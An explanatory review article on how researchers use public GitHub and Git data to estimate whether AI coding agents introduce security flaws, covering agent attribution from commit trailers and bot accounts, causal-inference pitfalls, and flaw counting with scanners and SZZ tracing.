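# Measuring the security effects of AI coding agents from public repository data

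## What does a repository record, and what does it mean to say an agent caused a flaw?

Coding agents are programs in which a large language model reads, edits, tests and commits code for a user. They became common in 2025, and academics and security firms have since used public code repositories to try to determine whether agents make software less secure. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Most public repositories are on the hosting site GitHub. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of an agent by mid-October 2025.

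Public repository data cost little, cover millions of changes and come from real work. But any claim that an agent made things worse compares the code a developer ended up with to the code the same developer would have written that week without the agent. A public history contains only the first, flaws included.

### What Git keeps

Nearly all of these projects use Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in a project's history, but in practice it is one recorded change, with an author, a date, a message and the changed lines. Git takes the author's name from the settings on the committing machine. The message is free text, but it can end with trailers, which Git's documentation describes as structured "key: value" lines, such as "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and e-mail address. The most important trailer here is "Co-authored-by:",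 which many agents add to credit themselves, though Git does not check whether the credit is true.

Developers who work together on GitHub usually put their commits on a side branch and open a pull request, a proposed set of commits that others can review before someone merges it into the main branch. An ordinary merge keeps every commit. A squash merge replaces them all with one new commit. The person merging can edit that commit's message, according to GitHub's *Pull request merges*, so a trailer can disappear here too. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) describes a feature that took three weeks, twenty commits and several reviewers, but after squashing appears as one change by one author on one date. The pull request's own page may still list the original commits, but a researcher who reads only the main branch won't see them.

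Squash merging is common. Bock and colleagues looked at 341,397 public projects, each with more than 1,000 commits, and found at least one squash merge in 39% of them by 2025, up from 18% in 2016. This complicates security research because a developer can introduce a flaw and repair it within one pull request, and after a squash the main branch has no record of either change.

### One change, from prompt to public history

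Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with tools, to reach a goal. The surrounding software sends the model the task. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to search files, edit a file or run the tests, the software executes it, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The loop stops when the model replies that the task is complete.

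Suppose a developer asks such an agent to add a password-reset page to a web shop. The agent finds the existing login code, writes a first version, runs the tests, reads an error message and writes a second version. The second version inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into a database query, which would let an attacker run their own database commands. The developer notices the problem and complains, and the agent fixes it. The developer then rewrites two functions by hand, deletes a third and tells the agent to commit. The agent commits the code with its trailer. A colleague reviews the pull request, asks for a limit on the number of reset attempts, gets it in another commit, and squash-merges the pull request.

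The main branch now shows one commit, with the developer's name, a date, the final lines and perhaps the trailer. Git never recorded the prompt, the complaint or the abandoned versions. The commit doesn't show which lines the developer retyped and which the agent produced, or whether the developer supervised the agent closely or not at all. Some agents keep detailed logs, and OpenAI's Codex links to them from its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues note that the public cannot open those links.

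*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of the missing record of what happens before a commit, using almost 18,000 agent sessions across more than 700 repositories that developers had agreed to log in public. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into commits and people threw away about 30%. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, interrupted it or objected to its work in half of their prompts. In 25% of sessions the human wrote all of the committed code, and the agent helped with explanation, debugging or Git commands. If the agent ran the commit command in one of those sessions, the commit's trailer could credit it with code that it did not write. People who install a public logging tool are early adopters, so these percentages may not hold for everyone.

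Older AI tools left fewer traces in a repository than agents do. A completion tool, such as GitHub Copilot in its original 2021 form, suggests the next line or block while the developer types. The developer accepts the suggestion and commits it later by hand, so the result looks identical to a human commit, as Bock and colleagues point out. Agents leave more traces because they act on the repository themselves: trailers, dedicated accounts, branch names that start with "codex/", and instruction files with names like CLAUDE.md. For a while in spring 2026, trailers became a less reliable way to tell the two kinds of tool apart. Heise's *WTF* reported that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had begun to add a Copilot trailer by default, even when the developer had used only inline completions. Users complained of wrong credits, and Microsoft switched the default off again, according to Windows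 Central's *This could cost people their jobs*.

An agent-credited commit is one whose public record names an agent. An agent can help write a commit without being named in that record. In one project where agents generated all the code, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, found an agent's name on only 788 of 2,778 commits. Pull requests that agents open also contain other people's work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that agents made an average of 78.8% of the commits in these pull requests, excluding Codex, which does not sign its commits.

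### What counts as a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit, like the database query in the password-reset example. The same query may be harmless in a script that only its author can run.

A secret is a credential, such as a password or an API key (a string that lets a program use a paid or private service). Committing one to a public repository leaks it, even if the program works correctly. Deleting the line in a later commit leaves the secret in the earlier one, so the owner has to cancel the credential.

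This research often uses three labels. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a type of weakness, such as CWE-89, the injection of commands into database queries in any program. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a single vulnerability with a public number. CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that set off emergency patching around the world in December 2021. An advisory is the published notice about a vulnerability, and usually lists the affected versions, the severity and the fix. A flaw gets a CVE number only after someone finds and reports it, which seldom happens for hobby projects, so a project with a low CVE count may have few flaws or may not have been examined.

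### The comparison that nobody can observe

In standard statistical notation, Y(1) is the number of flaws in a piece of programming work if the developer uses an agent, and Y(0) is the number if the same developer does the same work without one. The causal effect of the agent on that work is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." If the developer used the agent, the repository holds Y(1), but there is no record of Y(0) anywhere.

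One way round this is to give up on the single case and estimate an average. For the question here a natural choice is the average over the work for which people actually used an agent:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | used the agent]

where E stands for the average and the bar means "among those who". Researchers can estimate the Y(1) part from agent-written code, provided that they can identify it and count its flaws. The Y(0) part they must borrow from elsewhere, typically from commits by people who did not use an agent, and the borrowing brings in an error of its own:

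observed difference = effect on users + (E[Y(0) | used the agent] − E[Y(0) | did not use it])

The bracket measures how far the two groups would have differed if nobody had used an agent. Suppose agent users leave 6 flaws per 100 tasks and non-users leave 4, so the observed difference is +2. Suppose also that the users gave the agent their login and payment code, which is easy to get wrong, and would have left 7 flaws per 100 tasks by hand. Then the bracket is +3 and the agent's true effect is −1. The agent prevented flaws, but anyone who took the observed difference as the agent's effect would conclude that it added them.

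The kind of task is a confounder in this example because it affects both whether someone uses an agent and how many flaws the work contains. Experience and deadlines could also be confounders. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier software research. Observational studies had routinely credited continuous integration (the automatic building and testing of every change) with improving software quality, until a later causal analysis found that project age confounded the relation.

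An agent's effect also depends on what "without the agent" means. Holland stressed that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes two aspirins for a headache but might otherwise have taken none, or three, or two paracetamol. A developer without an agent might write the code by hand, use a completion tool, paste an answer from a forum, or drop the idea. If the developer would have dropped the idea, Y(0) is zero flaws because there is no code, and almost any agent-written program looks harmful by comparison.

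Dawid and colleagues also separate two questions that people tend to confuse when arguing about AI-written code. One is whether agents raise the number of flaws on average, which concerns the effects of a cause, and the other is whether an agent caused a particular CVE, which concerns the cause of an effect. The second is much harder, and even a perfect randomised trial gives only a range for the answer. The risk ratio (RR) is the frequency of the outcome with the exposure divided by its frequency without. Without confounding, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is at least 1 − 1/RR. In the aspirin example, 30% of patients recover with the drug and 12% without, so RR is 2.5 and the chance that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%.

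The same bound applies to an imaginary trial in which 6% of agent-assisted tasks and 4% of unassisted ones contain a vulnerability. RR is 1.5, and the probability that the agent caused any one of the vulnerabilities in its group lies between one third and one. If agents lowered the average rate of vulnerabilities, the lower bound would be zero, but the agent might still have caused a particular flaw. Even a long, well-documented list of vulnerabilities in agent-written code therefore cannot show whether agents raise or lower the total. Showing that the agent caused a flaw also would not clear anyone else, since the agent's mistake and a reviewer's inattention can both be causes of the same flaw.

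### Four quantities behind one claim

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, defined for a specific population and comparison. The claim "agents make code less secure" could refer to at least four estimands.

For *flaws in the same task*, the task is fixed and Y is the number of flaws in the finished work. Laboratory experiments can measure this directly. The early experiments tested completion assistants and had mixed results. According to the summary by Robbes and colleagues, two found little or no difference in security, and another found less secure code with AI help across six tasks.

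*Flaws per line.* In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, before and after each commit. Per 1,000 added lines, they counted 0.47 new findings where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, 0.15 where human and agent shared the writing, and 0.12 where the human wrote it all. That is a large gap, but the rate depends on the number of lines as well as the number of flaws. If a person solves a task in 100 lines with one flaw, and an agent solves it in 250 lines with two, the agent's code has fewer flaws per line (8 per 1,000 against 10) but twice as many in total. SWE-chat's overall rate is only 0.13. If that figure pools all the added lines, the almost wholly agent-written commits supplied only a few per cent of them, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The other groups must then include some very large commits,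 and if those contain bulk material with little for a scanner to flag, they lower the human rate.

The number of *flaws per project per month* is closer to what a maintainer has to deal with, because it includes flaws in any extra work the agent makes possible. If the agent helps a team ship twice as many features, the code has twice as many places where flaws can occur.

The total number of flaws across all public code also includes those in projects that would not exist without agents, and those that spread between projects through copied code and shared libraries. The usual statistical set-up excludes such spread by assuming that one unit's outcome does not depend on whether other units receive the treatment, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains. When a popular library takes in an agent's flaw, projects that never used an agent inherit it, and a comparison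 of projects that use agents with those that don't can miss the damage because both groups have the flaw.

A simple identity connects the rate per line with the totals:

total flaws = commits × lines per commit × flaws per line

The numbers below are invented, for one project in a month without agents and a month with them.

| | Without agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 100 | 160 | +60% |
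| Lines per commit | 50 | 75 | +50% |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.6 | −40% |
| Flaws per commit | 0.05 | 0.045 | −10% |
| Total new flaws | 5.0 | 7.2 | +44% |

New code here has fewer flaws per line and slightly fewer per commit, but the project takes on 44% more flaws each month. The claim "agents make code less secure" is therefore false if it refers to the rate per line and true if it refers to the project's monthly total. Because the project now adds 2.4 times as many lines, the rate per line would have to drop by more than 58% before the monthly total fell. Conversely, if agents wrote code with more flaws per line but developers used them to write less of it, the total could go down. Baumann and colleagues expect both the rate and the volume to rise, though they say only that the number of new security issues "might increase".

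## How can researchers tell that an agent wrote a commit?

To separate agent-written commits from human ones, researchers mostly look for traces that agents leave around the code, because the code itself is a poor guide to who wrote it. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for 63 agents using almost 200 patterns: 93 for file names, 79 for authors and co-authors, 20 for branch names and 4 for labels.

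### What each trace proves

A bot account is the most reliable evidence that an agent wrote a commit. Devin, a cloud-based agent, commits under its own account, so the author field names Devin rather than the user. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, checked 184 commits from bot accounts by hand and found no false matches. But many agents have no such account, and a bot account doesn't show how closely a person steered the work.

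An agent often commits under the developer's name and adds a signature to the message, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or a co-author trailer. The signature shows that the agent contributed to the commit, but not how much. Khosravani and Mockus judged that a human had written the commit and merely credited the agent in only 7 of 146 correct matches. However, they relied on the message and a link to the project, neither of which records who wrote the code. In the session logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, humans wrote all of the committed code in a quarter of sessions.

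Aider, an open-source agent for the command line, adds "(aider)" to the developer's own name in the author field. Khosravani and Mockus found 25,215 such commits by 355 developers in data up to December 2024, when only four projects had an Aider configuration file. Searching by name can also return commits by people, since Claude is also a first name. They checked one batch of eight commits from a search for authors called "Claude", and none came from the agent.

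A configuration file is much weaker evidence that an agent wrote a commit. CLAUDE.md, for example, holds instructions that Claude Code reads when a conversation starts, often about a project's layout and conventions. The file shows that somebody set up the agent, but not that the agent wrote any particular commit. File names can also be ambiguous. AGENTS.md indicated Codex at first, but dozens of agents now read it. Robbes and colleagues dropped CONVENTIONS.md, a file name Aider's website recommends, from their search because so many projects use it for rules aimed at humans.

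Branch names and labels apply to whole pull requests rather than individual commits. Codex does not sign its commits, so a "codex/" branch is often the only evidence that it took part. Robbes and colleagues therefore count every commit by the pull request's author on such a branch as agent-assisted. This captures Codex's work but also includes anything the developer added by hand. Few traces of any kind identify the language model the agent used.

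### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus combined several of these traces in World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million Git repositories. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, Claude Code's bot account had made 28,154 commits. Adding commits with a Claude signature in the message raised the count to 850,157. A study that looked only for the bot account would have missed 97% of these commits and ranked Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second.

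They also labelled 495 matches by hand to estimate precision, the share of matches that are correct. Precision for message signatures, across several agents, was 75% in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data. The lower figure matters because signatures supply nearly all of Claude Code's total. If a quarter of its signature matches were false, about 645,000 real commits would remain, and a count based on the bot account would be too low by a factor of 23 rather than 30.

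Recall, the share of all agent commits that a search finds, is unknown because nobody has a complete list to check against. Some of the census's searches missed all or nearly all of an agent's commits. The first pattern for Replit, a service for building apps in the browser, matched four commits in the October 2025 data, and a corrected pattern matched 312,705. For Cursor, an agent built into a code editor, Khosravani and Mockus report zero commits. That count can't be right, because by the same month Robbes and colleagues had found about 40,700 commits on GitHub with the Cursor agent's e-mail address as author or co-author. The census had searched for "[cursor]" in authors' names, and no name contained it.

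Khosravani and Mockus then compared their counts with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is rarely detectable in commits, and Claude Code is rarely detectable in pull requests. The columns cover different periods, but even when the periods match, AIDev's pull request data misses 79% of the repositories where the commit census found Claude Code. The census finds only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

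Khosravani and Mockus blame squash merges, which erase the credit when Codex's work reaches the main branch. A simpler explanation is that Codex never credits itself in its commits, so there is little credit to erase. Either way, a security study of "AI coding agents" largely covers Codex if it uses pull requests, and to a great extent Claude Code if it uses commit trailers, so two such studies could reach opposite results and both be correct.

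The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared the two using only Devin, which is common in both, to hold the agent constant. Among Devin's pull requests with a standard task prefix in the title, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among its commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. They conclude that the work researchers observe an agent doing depends more on how people deploy it than on the agent itself.

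The reversal is real, but its explanation is less certain. The pull requests date from before August 2025 and the commits from December 2025 onwards, and the two sets don't come from the same repositories. More importantly, a pull request that adds one feature may contain one commit that adds it and four that repair it. This work would count as a feature if classified by the pull request's title, but mostly as fixes if classified by commit. Researchers who compare agents with humans therefore need to use the same unit for both to avoid confusing feature work with repairs.

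### Agent files without agent commits

*Agentic Much?* also estimates how many projects use agents at all. Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 recently active GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of them (12.1%) had agent files or named such files in .gitignore, which lists files for Git to leave out of the history. Another 12,951 had no agent files but had agent-credited work in their commits or pull requests. Together, the two groups make up 22.2% of the projects, up from the team's estimate of 15 to 19% four months earlier.

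Only 61% of the projects with agent files had any commits credited to an agent, although the other 6,027 had apparently set one up too.

This gap leads to a higher estimate of adoption. If only 61.03% of the projects that use agents can be identified from commits, then the 12,951 projects without files represent about 21,220 (12,951 ÷ 0.6103), and total adoption is 28.7%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches. It assumes that a project's chance of being identified from commits doesn't depend on whether it has agent files, which is probably untrue here. Developers who tell an agent not to sign its commits may well keep its files out of the repository too, which would make 28.7% too low. The estimate would be too high if developers on some of the 6,027 projects tried an agent once and gave up, as they may have.

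One check suggests that when a project's commits stop crediting an agent, hidden use is a more likely explanation than abandonment. Robbes and colleagues examined the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in the share of commits credited to agents. Half of them had added or edited an agent file since the drop. People who have given up on an agent seldom update its instructions, so many of these projects probably kept using agents without crediting them.

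False matches seem to be a smaller problem. The team checked about 400 each of commits, files and pull requests, and found clear errors in 2% of the commits and almost none of the files or pull requests. But they sampled only from projects that had both agent files and agent-credited commits, where a match is most likely to be genuine.

### Credit is voluntary

A credit line appears only if the vendor, the developer and the project all allow it. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn this off, and Codex users can change the "codex/" prefix. Robbes and colleagues found guidance files that forbid the agent ever to sign, and their adoption study mentions an automated workflow that strips Codex's labels from pull requests. Other developers prefer to check the changes and make the commit themselves, without trying to hide the agent's involvement.

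A search for agent trailers can miss all the AI-assisted work in a set of repositories. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied repositories from three years of a Cornell Tech course on interactive devices, which required students to disclose any use of AI. In 2025, 66% of active repositories named AI tools in their README files, the text pages that introduce a project. Some of those tools were parts of the devices, but 42% of repositories credited a tool with a specific piece of work. Yet none of the 23,065 student commits from all three years had an agent trailer.

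Project rules can raise the rate of disclosure without any change in AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 quantum-computing projects with 8 other scientific projects written in Python. All eight of the other projects ask about AI in the template that contributors fill in when they open a pull request, but only three of the quantum projects do. In the first nine months of 2026, the median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median project in the other group. However, in a survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered the question said that they used AI for quantum tasks, so the low disclosure rate does not show that quantum programmers avoid AI.

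A project's disclosure rate sometimes depends mostly on one person. In one project that Li and colleagues examined, half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. Comparing the flaws in those commits with the flaws in the rest of the project would mainly compare this maintainer with everyone else.

Defaults also change, as they did for Copilot's trailer in VS Code. The setting that controls it, git.addAICoAuthor, arrived in version 1.110, which Microsoft released on 4 March 2026, according to Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). It was off by default at first, but on 16 April a member of the VS Code team merged a change that set the default to "all". It's FOSS reported that no release note mentioned the change. According to Heise, some users deleted the Copilot line from their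 commit messages by hand and found that it had returned after publishing. Counts of Copilot trailers could therefore rise steeply after this change and fall steeply after Microsoft reversed it, even if no developer had changed how they worked.

### Inferring an agent from style

Agents that aren't credited may still be identifiable by how they write. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tested this on 33,580 pull requests from the five agents in AIDev. He trained a classifier to identify the agent from 41 measurements of each pull request, such as the length of commit messages, the number of bullet points and how evenly the changes were spread across files. On pull requests it had not seen in training, the classifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97.2%, out of a maximum of 100%.

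That number does not show that the classifier can tell agent work from human work. The classifier had to choose between five agents, with no option for "human", so it would have attributed a pull request to an agent even if a person had written it without one. The number is also an average weighted by the number of pull requests, 65% of which came from Codex. The classifier recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests. Ghaleb suggests that the method can detect undisclosed agent work, but leaves testing this to future research.

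Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), came closer to a test and also exposed a problem with his first classifier. That classifier's most informative measurement was the share of commit messages with more than one line. *AgenTag* removed trailers before measuring anything, and this share fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. Much of the apparent writing habit was just the trailer crediting the agent, which undisclosed work lacks.

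AgenTag is a new classifier that can identify agents without trailers, links to the agent's website or mentions of the agent's name. In Ghaleb's tests, it used the text of commits and pull requests to distinguish the five agents, with an F1 of 0.973 with these markers and 0.947 without them. For Claude Code, removing the markers lowered the score from 0.717 to 0.446. This drop matters because Claude Code commits under the developer's own account, so a user who removes its trailer removes most of what identifies it.

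Ghaleb also added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human. AgenTag separated these from agents' pull requests with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 when it used only the title and description. The two groups therefore differ in style, but it is unclear whether undisclosed agent work would show the same difference.

There are good reasons to doubt that a classifier trained on these examples would detect undisclosed agent use. The agent examples came from pull requests already identified by an account, a platform or a trailer. Nearly all of the signal is in the descriptions and messages, and someone who uses an agent without disclosing it may rewrite its description or write one from scratch. When the task was to name the agent, the changed code alone scored only 0.59 on a balanced sample, and adding it to the other information did not help. The models that processed the code read at most 4,000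 characters of it and were not trained for this task, so better models might do more. A classifier could also mistake human code for an agent's. Since October 2025, Copilot has been able to write the commit message for any edit a person makes on GitHub's website (GitHub, 2025), so human code can carry an AI-written message.

The "human" examples are also flawed. At least 5% of them disclosed help from an agent in their own text, and any that used an agent without disclosing it remain in the set. The human examples also came from projects with more than 500 stars, while the agents' pull requests came from projects with more than 100, so a classifier could learn differences in project popularity rather than differences between people and agents.

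Even if a classifier kept its accuracy, many of the pull requests it flagged would be human-written where hidden agent work is rare. Suppose it catches 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. If agents wrote 100 of 1,000 unlabelled pull requests, it would flag 89 of those 100 and 99 of the 900 human ones, so more than half of the flagged pull requests would be human-written.

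Classifiers that look only at the code have a longer history. Ghaleb's fingerprinting paper cites one that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy, partly by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. A ten-line change to an existing file provides much less evidence for such a classifier, especially after a person has edited it. The patterns that identify AI-generated text also change as new models are released. Parreira and colleagues counted phrases typical of ChatGPT in 2023 and found them equally common in student READMEs from 2023 and 2025, although the share of repositories naming AI tools had nearly doubled. They suspect that developers had trained the newer models not to use those phrases.

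Using such a classifier can also bias security research. Ghaleb's measurements include the number of added lines and changed files, and agent-credited commits tend to be larger than human ones. A researcher who used the classifier to find agent commits would partly be selecting large commits, which have more room for flaws no matter who wrote them.

### What hidden agent work does to a comparison

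Most studies settle for visible credit and treat everything else as human. The error that this causes can be worked out. Let pA be the share of agent-assisted commits that contain a flaw, pH the same share for human commits, and c the share of the supposedly human group that an agent in fact helped write. Then

observed ratio = pA / ((1 − c)·pH + c·pA)

If agent commits have a flaw rate (pA) of 3%, human commits have a flaw rate (pH) of 1%, and agents wrote 30% of the commits labelled "human" (c), the true ratio is 3. The "human" group has a flaw rate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%, so the study reports 3 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.9. If agents were instead three times safer than humans, the same contamination would make them look only 2.4 times safer. Contamination pulls every ratio towards 1. With c at 30%, the study could never observe a ratio above 1/c, or about 3.3, even if agents were a hundred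 times worse.

The size of c depends on how common agents are and what share of their commits the search misses. Suppose agents help with 40 of every 100 commits, and the search finds the half that carry a credit. The other 20 are counted among the 80 "human" commits, so c is 25%. If the search looked only for bot accounts and caught 3% of agent commits, c would be about 39%. As more developers use agents, c rises even if the share of agent commits carrying a credit stays the same, so a constant difference between agents and humans would appear to shrink from year to year.

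The agent group can also include human-written commits, for example when Copilot automatically adds its trailer to human code. If humans wrote a quarter of the commits credited to agents in the first example, the group's flaw rate would fall from 3% to 2.5% and the observed ratio to about 1.6.

As a remedy, Ghaleb recommends taking the human code from before agents existed, which brings c close to zero. But the comparison then also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime, and human code from after 2021 may still contain suggestions from completion tools.

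Contamination is certain to pull the ratio towards 1 only if credited and hidden agent work are equally flawed. Researchers could then treat their results as cautious estimates. But the two kinds of work may differ, because people decide for themselves whether to leave the credit in. In the invented examples below, half of all agent work carries a credit, human commits have a flaw rate of 1%, and c is 30%.

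| Who leaves the credit in | Flaws in credited agent work | Flaws in hidden agent work | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 3% | 3% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Mostly careless users | 5% | 1% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mostly careful users | 2% | 4% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Mostly careless users | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mostly careful users | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If careless users disclose their agent use more often than careful users do, the study can exaggerate a real difference or show one that doesn't exist. If careful users disclose more often, a threefold difference nearly disappears, and agents that are no safer than humans look more than twice as safe. The formula cannot correct for this because it requires the flaw rate of the undisclosed work, which nobody can observe.

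Nobody has measured which kind of user discloses more, and the clues conflict. Projects about language models and agents have unusually many agent files, but their share of commits credited to agents is no higher than average. Robbes and colleagues suspect that people who know the tools well also know how to turn the credit off. If so, less experienced users, who keep the default settings, would be over-represented in the credited group. But some of the best-established scientific projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, and contributors who honestly do so in a project that reviews every change are unlikely to be careless.

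## How are security flaws counted, and which ones are missed?

After deciding which commits to credit to agents, researchers have to count the flaws in them. They can run a code scanner before and after each commit, search for leaked credentials, trace published vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them, or ask a language model to review the code. Each method misses some flaws, and the missed flaws are not a random sample.

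### Code scanners

Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn of likely flaws. Simple tools, such as the Semgrep scanner that Baumann and colleagues used, look for dangerous patterns. More elaborate ones follow values through the program to check whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation.

Researchers measure a single commit by comparing the warnings from just before it with those from just after, and counting any that appear only afterward as new. They must match warnings by rule, file and surrounding code rather than by line number, because adding ten lines at the top of a file moves every later warning down by ten. Even with this matching, if a commit moves an old function into a new file, the function's old warnings may look new.

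Counting scanner warnings works on any commit, even in a hobby project whose flaws will never get a CVE number. But some warnings are false alarms, and these can hide a real difference between agents and humans. Suppose agents leave 0.2 real flaws per 1,000 lines and humans leave 0.1. A scanner catches half of them and also raises 0.2 false alarms per 1,000 lines, regardless of who wrote the code. The study would count 0.30 warnings per 1,000 lines for agents and 0.25 for humans, a difference of only 20%, even though agents left twice as many flaws.

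The tool used can also determine what "insecure" means. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a code snippet insecure if ESBMC, a tool that checks a program's possible executions up to a set limit, flagged a bug in it. By that definition, about 48% of the snippets from five language models were insecure, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. An attacker may not be able to exploit a bug in a short test program.

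Scanners are better at detecting dangerous code than at detecting that necessary code is missing. CVE-2026-31998, for example, affected OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. One of its chat plugins could restrict access to a list of permitted users, but if the owner left the list empty, the plugin let in anyone who could message it. The code is an ordinary list lookup, so a scanner could flag it only if it had a rule for what an empty list should mean. Such flaws are common. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) breaks down about 13,000 GitHub advisories, weighted towards 2026, of which 5.4% involve missing authorization and 6.0% incorrect authorization. If agents tend to omit permission checks while humans tend to write unsafe queries, scanner results will make the agents look safer than they are.

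### Secret scanners

A secret scanner searches the lines that a commit adds for strings that look like credentials. Many keys are easy to recognise because the provider gives them a fixed prefix, such as "ghp_" for one kind of GitHub token. Passwords have no fixed form, so some scanners measure how random a string looks, using its entropy per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. The password "summer2024" scores 2.9 bits. A Git commit identifier, which is 40 random-looking digits and letters, typically scores about 3.7 and is no secret at all. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would therefore miss the password and flag the identifier.

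Example keys in tests and documentation cause more false alarms. Some scanners reduce these by testing whether each key works on the provider's service, but then they miss keys that their owners cancelled before the scan. GitHub can also reject an upload that contains a recognisable key, which keeps those leaks out of the public record. If a developer pastes one key into ten files, that is one leaked secret, ten findings and perhaps one commit, so two studies of the same leak can report different numbers.

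### Tracing a published vulnerability

A published vulnerability is less likely to be a false alarm, because somebody has usually confirmed it. But its advisory normally links to the commit that fixed the flaw, not the one that introduced it, and sometimes even the fix is hard to find. *Favia* (2026) points out that earlier tests made the search look too easy, because they mixed the fix with random commits rather than with other security-related ones.

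Researchers usually trace a fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw using SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ runs "git blame" on the lines that the fix deleted or changed to find the last commit that touched each line before the fix. Those commits are suspected of introducing the flaw.

The history of CVE-2018-1322 shows how this can go wrong. Apache Syncope, a system for managing user accounts, hid users' security answers from search results but still allowed searching and sorting by them, so an attacker could work them out. The code contained a list of fields to exclude from searches, and the security answer was not on it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-SZZ*, traced the list through four commits:

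| Commit | Change to the list of excluded fields | Flaw present afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates it, with the password but not the security answer | Yes |
| 2 | Expands it from two fields to five | Yes |
| 3 | Removes a field called "realm" | Yes |
| 4 (the fix) | Adds the security answer and two other fields | No |

Plain SZZ stops at commit 3, the last one to touch the line before the fix. V-SZZ, a variant for vulnerabilities, keeps going back while the line stays similar enough, and stops at commit 2. Human annotators chose commit 1. If an agent had made commit 3, a study using plain SZZ would have attributed someone else's omission to the agent. The fix also changed code in seven other places unrelated to the cause, and SZZ traces deleted lines from those too.

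In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often automated methods misidentify the commit that introduced a vulnerability. They identified the introducing commits by hand for 557 recent fixes to C and C++ vulnerabilities in 205 projects, then compared the results of several methods, including their own D-SZZ. Another method, Vercation, uses a language model to choose the lines to trace.

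| Method | Introducing commits found (recall) | Named commits that are correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 42% | 18% |
| V-SZZ | 59% | 24% |
| Vercation | 34% | 46% |
| D-SZZ | 73% | 29% |

Each fix had exactly one correct answer, so these percentages imply that for 100 fixes D-SZZ would name about 253 commits, 73 of them correctly and 180 wrongly. If a tenth of the commits in each group credited an agent, a study that accepted every match would correctly link agents to about 7 vulnerabilities and wrongly link them to about 18.

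The errors can also bias the comparison between agents and humans. Qi and colleagues found that two of the other methods tended to choose commits too close to the fix. Because agents became common only in 2025, this wrongly attributes flaws from old human commits to recent ones, which an agent is more likely to have written. Choosing commits too far back has the opposite effect.

### When there is no old line to trace

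SZZ fails completely if a fix only adds lines, because "git blame" then has no deleted line to trace. This was true of 87 of the 557 fixes (16%), and it happens most naturally when the flaw is a missing check. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, where a fix added three lines to test for a null pointer and deleted nothing.

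D-SZZ works around this by identifying the variable that the new check protects and tracing a nearby existing statement that uses it. Risse and Böhme instead gave Claude Code the fix and the history of every file that the fix changed. In the kernel example, the agent took the function's name from the fix, searched the history for it, and found the commit that introduced the function.

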